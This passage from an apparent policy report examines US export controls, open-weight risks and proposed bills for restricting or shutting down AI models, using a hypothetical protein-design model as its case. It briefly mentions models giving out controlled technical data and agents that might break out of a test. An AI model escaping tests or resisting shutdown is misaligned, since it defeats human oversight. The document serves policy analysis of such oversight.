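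However, a 0Y521 entry applies only to items subject to the regulations. If the protein team posted its weights publicly the day after BIS published the entry, the control wouldn't apply to the weights. A company that sold a similar model to selected drug makers would need licences for its foreign customers. A temporary code is therefore a reasonable way to control a private model with unexpected abilities, but a bad way to control an open one. Publishing a precise description also shows foreign rivals which abilities the United States considers most valuable.

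### Anyone can alter open weights

Suppose the protein team does test its model, finds it harmless and posts the weights with the reviewers' approval. Six months later, somebody fine-tunes a copy on toxin data, producing a model the reviewers never assessed.

The best-known case involves Meta's open-weight model Llama. In 2024, as Cremean recounts, Reuters revealed that Chinese research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had used Llama to build a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the work was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to take the model back.

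Within days of the report, Meta opened Llama to American national security agencies and their contractors. American policy on open weights has hardly changed since then. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS later rescinded, exempted open weights, and developers can still post them as freely as Meta could in 2024.

Congress had considered a stricter approach in the ENFORCE Act of 2024, which would have let BIS require licences for AI systems that posed a serious security risk, including any that "could foreseeably be modified" to do so. That wording directly addressed later alteration, but almost any capable model could meet it. Cremean worried that it would cover ordinary commercial systems, such as the face recognition that banks use to identify customers. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

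The Llama case is a weaker argument for American controls now than it was in 2024, because a military laboratory in Beijing can start from a capable Chinese model instead. Specialised models can be harder to replace. If the protein model is much better than any alternative, a foreign weapons programme can't switch to an equally good local one, so keeping the weights private would make a real difference.

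Brockmann of SIPRI proposes clearer guidance on the export control tests for software and technology, and new control list entries for sensitive AI. He also wants governments to announce which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. He suggests extending the controls on military end use beyond embargoed countries to other destinations and users with a high risk of diversion or serious human rights abuses.

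These proposals respond to a lack of international rules. Brockmann points out that treaties forbid helping others acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so officials know when to refuse a licence for AI that would support such a programme. For conventional weapons, the Arms Trade Treaty and the Geneva Conventions impose more general duties. No agreement specifies which military uses of AI are too dangerous to support, even after years of debate about software that selects targets.

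Clearer end-use rules would help an exporter who deals with a known customer. If a foreign defence company asked the protein team to fine-tune the model, the export officer could check the request against a published position instead of guessing. Brockmann mentions specialised audits that use digital forensics to detect violations, which are more realistic for a large contractor than for a university group.

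None of this would have stopped the Llama project, because the Chinese researchers didn't need to ask Meta for anything. Agreement among governments would also be slow, because Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member. National or European guidance is therefore likely to come sooner than a new entry on its common control list.

The more useful precautions come before the weights are public. Besides testing a fine-tuned copy, the protein team could keep the 60,000 measurements private and train the public version without them. A determined laboratory could repeat the experiments, but that would take months of skilled work, compared with perhaps a weekend for fine-tuning.

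### Answers can contain controlled information

Suppose the laboratory keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a website. A user in another country asks for a protein and receives a new design. The Commerce Department's control list includes some toxins and genetic elements, and unpublished information about how to produce one of them could be controlled technology. No export officer can classify that information before the model generates it.

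The Law Reform Institute tested whether general language models already give answers that would probably count as controlled technical data, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. The institute worked with an expert who used to help the State Department decide which items fall under its rules for military technology. They asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions covering several categories of the US Munitions List. Every model gave such answers in at least one category.

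The testers used no jailbreaks, so a determined user could probably get more. But they didn't check the answers by building anything from them, which is a serious limitation because a plausible but wrong design for a guidance system isn't clearly information needed to make one. The article also gives no success rate, and it withholds the categories to avoid helping people evade the rules. The test is good evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show how common the problem is or how much a foreign engineer would gain.

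Developers might reply that their models learned from public text, so the answers count as published. Just Security gives three reasons why this doesn't always work:

- A model can combine scattered facts into something that no single source contained, or extrapolate beyond them.
- The State Department's rules recognise only certain channels of publication, such as libraries and bookshops, so text from a website may count as published under the Commerce Department's rules and not under the State Department's.
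- The model gives each answer to one person, which isn't publication to everyone.

The first reason is the strongest but also the hardest to apply, because someone would have to search the public literature to find out whether an answer was new.

The article concludes that the exporter is most plausibly the company that runs the model, since it decides who gets access and what safeguards to install. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company might be responsible even if a user tricked the model. The article does not cover open-weight models because they raise different issues. If the protein team posted its weights, users would run the model themselves, and it would be much harder to hold the laboratory responsible for a particular design.

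Even a company that wanted to comply with export controls would struggle. Classifying one piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can easily fake. Blocking every topic on the control lists would make a model useless for much of engineering. Foreign developers without comparable rules would take the company's customers.

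Just Security recommends that the government focus on the most sensitive technologies, accept imperfect filtering, and consider whether foreign models give the same answers. This is sensible. Companies already run classifiers for dangerous biology and cyberattacks, and could add a few more for subjects such as missile guidance. The new classifiers would also block some legitimate engineers, and officials would have to describe the sensitive subjects to the companies in some detail.

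A company's own staff are an easier problem. Foreign employees may use internal models that are more capable than the public ones and have fewer safeguards, so an answer containing controlled information could be a deemed export. The article recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. For an AI company, these would include screening staff and logging their queries to internal models.

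### The Remote Access Security Act

The best-supported bill in this area, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, would let BIS control access to a model but would not settle the legal status of the model's answers. It would add "remote access" to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as something BIS can control, alongside exports. The term would cover a foreign person's access to an item through a network, including the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

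Lawmakers mainly had advanced chips in mind, but the bill refers to any item under the Act's jurisdiction, which could include a hosted model. The bill would therefore remove much of the legal doubt about the June order, because BIS would no longer have to argue that answering a prompt is an export. The wording also seems to cover foreigners inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston who uses a model in a Virginia data centre, because the student and the model are in different places.

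The bill would leave the Secretary a lot of discretion, because it doesn't define a serious risk or require the Secretary to publish criteria. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations and explain the risk and the likely economic effects, but it wouldn't need their approval. Most BIS decisions would remain exempt from ordinary court review. A president who wanted to cut off a foreign rival's access to American AI would have a much firmer legal basis than Lutnick had in June.

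The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to the page *Remote Access Security Act* on the legislation tracker The Lobby. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which also has a companion bill that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025. In August 2026, the tracker PolicySoup still listed the House bill there.

In June 2026, two House members introduced a milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that it would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. The November rule on data centres has since dealt with part of the problem the bill's sponsors described, but such reports could still help officials find companies that hide their Chinese owners.

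### Nobody has to pass a case on

A week before the release, the postdoctoral researcher's tests show that the protein model is very good at making a dangerous virus bind to human cells. When the researcher asks about it, the grader says this isn't a matter of competitiveness, the export officer says the team is publishing openly, and the university's biology committee cites the exemption for computational work. All three are right, and the release goes ahead.

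The simplest remedy is to add a referral step to the laboratory's release review. The form would include a question about whether anyone had tested the model for dangerous abilities, and would list the person who must receive a worrying result and that person's deadline for responding. The Department of Energy already wants laboratories to notify the funding office before they publish work on a red topic, so a similar notice for dangerous results would fit the existing procedure. Staff at the Lawrence Livermore testbed could examine the model.

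This would take little effort, and it would have caught the hypothetical case. It would be less likely to catch teams that had run no tests, since they could truthfully report finding nothing. The form should therefore treat "not tested" as a reason for referral whenever a model works with pathogens or toxins. Whoever receives the referral also needs the authority to delay a release, because otherwise the referral would only record who knew about the concern.

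Two bills from July 2026 would give the federal government that authority over the largest models. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, the more detailed of the two, would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later substantial changes. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months would have to hire a licensed outside verifier with continuous access to their records.

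A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. This is exactly the duty that the protein case lacks. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use:

1. On a preliminary finding, the Secretary could issue a provisional order that expires after 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close.
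2. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding.
3. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it.
4. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

The order on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so the Secretary could have imposed the same pause with one provisional order. Anthropic would have learned the reasons and what it had to do, neither of which appeared in the June letter. But the Secretary would have needed to find a catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The software flaws that Amazon's researchers found might not have met that standard.

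The FRONTIER Act would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit is valuable, but officials could avoid it by citing another ground. The June letter cited military intelligence and emerging technology, and a future Secretary could argue that a similar letter had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

The AI Kill Switch Act would take a more direct approach by requiring developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the technical records.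 The sponsors complain that in June the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

Anthropic switched off two hosted models within hours in June, so the bill's technical shutdown requirement may add little for such products. It could matter more for agents that run on customers' computers or break out of a test. The bill would not help with weights that are already public, and it might discourage large developers from publishing weights, since they could no longer shut those models down as the law would require.

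The two bills also overlap. If Congress passed both without changes, Homeland Security could order a shutdown to prevent a catastrophe, while the FRONTIER Act reserved that decision for the Commerce Department. A developer that received conflicting instructions would need a court to decide which to follow.

Neither bill would cover the protein model. ESM3, one of the largest protein models of 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The Act would let officials raise its thresholds by regulation but doesn't provide for lowering them to include small, specialised models. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes a university giving away a model.

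| Bill | Who would decide | Effect on the protein model | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683 | Secretary of Commerce | Could restrict foreign users of a hosted version | Passed the House in January 2026; in a Senate committee in August |
| Cloud Security Act | Nobody; companies would report voluntarily | None | Introduced in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Secretary of Commerce | None; too little training computation | In House committees in September 2026 |
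| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Secretary of Homeland Security | None; too little revenue | Introduced in July 2026 |

The outlook for all four is poor. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that the chance to pass AI legislation before the midterm elections had essentially gone, though a few senators were still trying. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and reported that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

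### The case for leaving some gaps open

Every remedy would also slow harmless research, which makes up most of what these reviewers see. The burden would fall heavily on universities. According to National Science Foundation figures cited by Cremean, higher education carries out 46% of American basic research, and 83% of the doctorates international students earned in 2021 were in science and engineering. If those students needed licences to use models and cloud services, their universities would spend more on compliance, and AI research might shift further towards companies.

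The Department of Energy recognises this drawback in its own fields. In the matrix's notes on particle accelerators, the department estimates that only about 1,000 people worldwide specialise in one important technology and that the United States doesn't train enough of them. American researchers benefit from open collaboration because foreign groups are trying methods that nobody in the United States is studying. On another type of accelerator, where European and Asian programmes spend far more, the department warns: "Restriction without investment would cause the U.S. to be left behind."

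The argument about talent applies at least as well to AI. And if American review is strict, the best open protein model might simply come from another country and undergo fewer tests.

Delay can also lead to deaths. If a new virus were spreading, vaccine groups would want the protein model immediately, and a month of review could do more harm than the release. Export licensing is especially slow because several departments may have to examine an application and exchange questions. Cremean feared that the ENFORCE Act would extend such waits to models still in development. A firm deadline and an emergency route can limit the harm from delay, although either could let a dangerous release through.

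The most serious objection is that an official who can stop any release without stating a reason can use that power to help friends and punish critics. The Center for American Progress describes how this might work under the unpublished framework for frontier models. The administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The Center doesn't claim that either has happened.

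It nevertheless supports a temporary power to restrict models if the government must disclose its actions, developers can go to court, and Congress can perhaps overrule the decision. It recommends that these protections apply whichever law officials use, and that they cover open-weight models. That would close the loophole in the FRONTIER Act, under which officials could avoid the protections by citing a different ground. Full disclosure could sometimes expose a dangerous technique, but officials could publish the reasons in general terms and show a judge the details.

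Several of the easier remedies need no new federal power. The laboratory could run the postdoctoral researcher's tests on a fine-tuned copy and ask Livermore for a second opinion. It could then post the paper, the code and a version of the model trained without the mutation data, and share the dataset only with vaccine groups that applied for it. Because the dataset would no longer be public, the export officer would have to check who those groups were. These steps might delay the release by a month, and the university would have to agree to wait.
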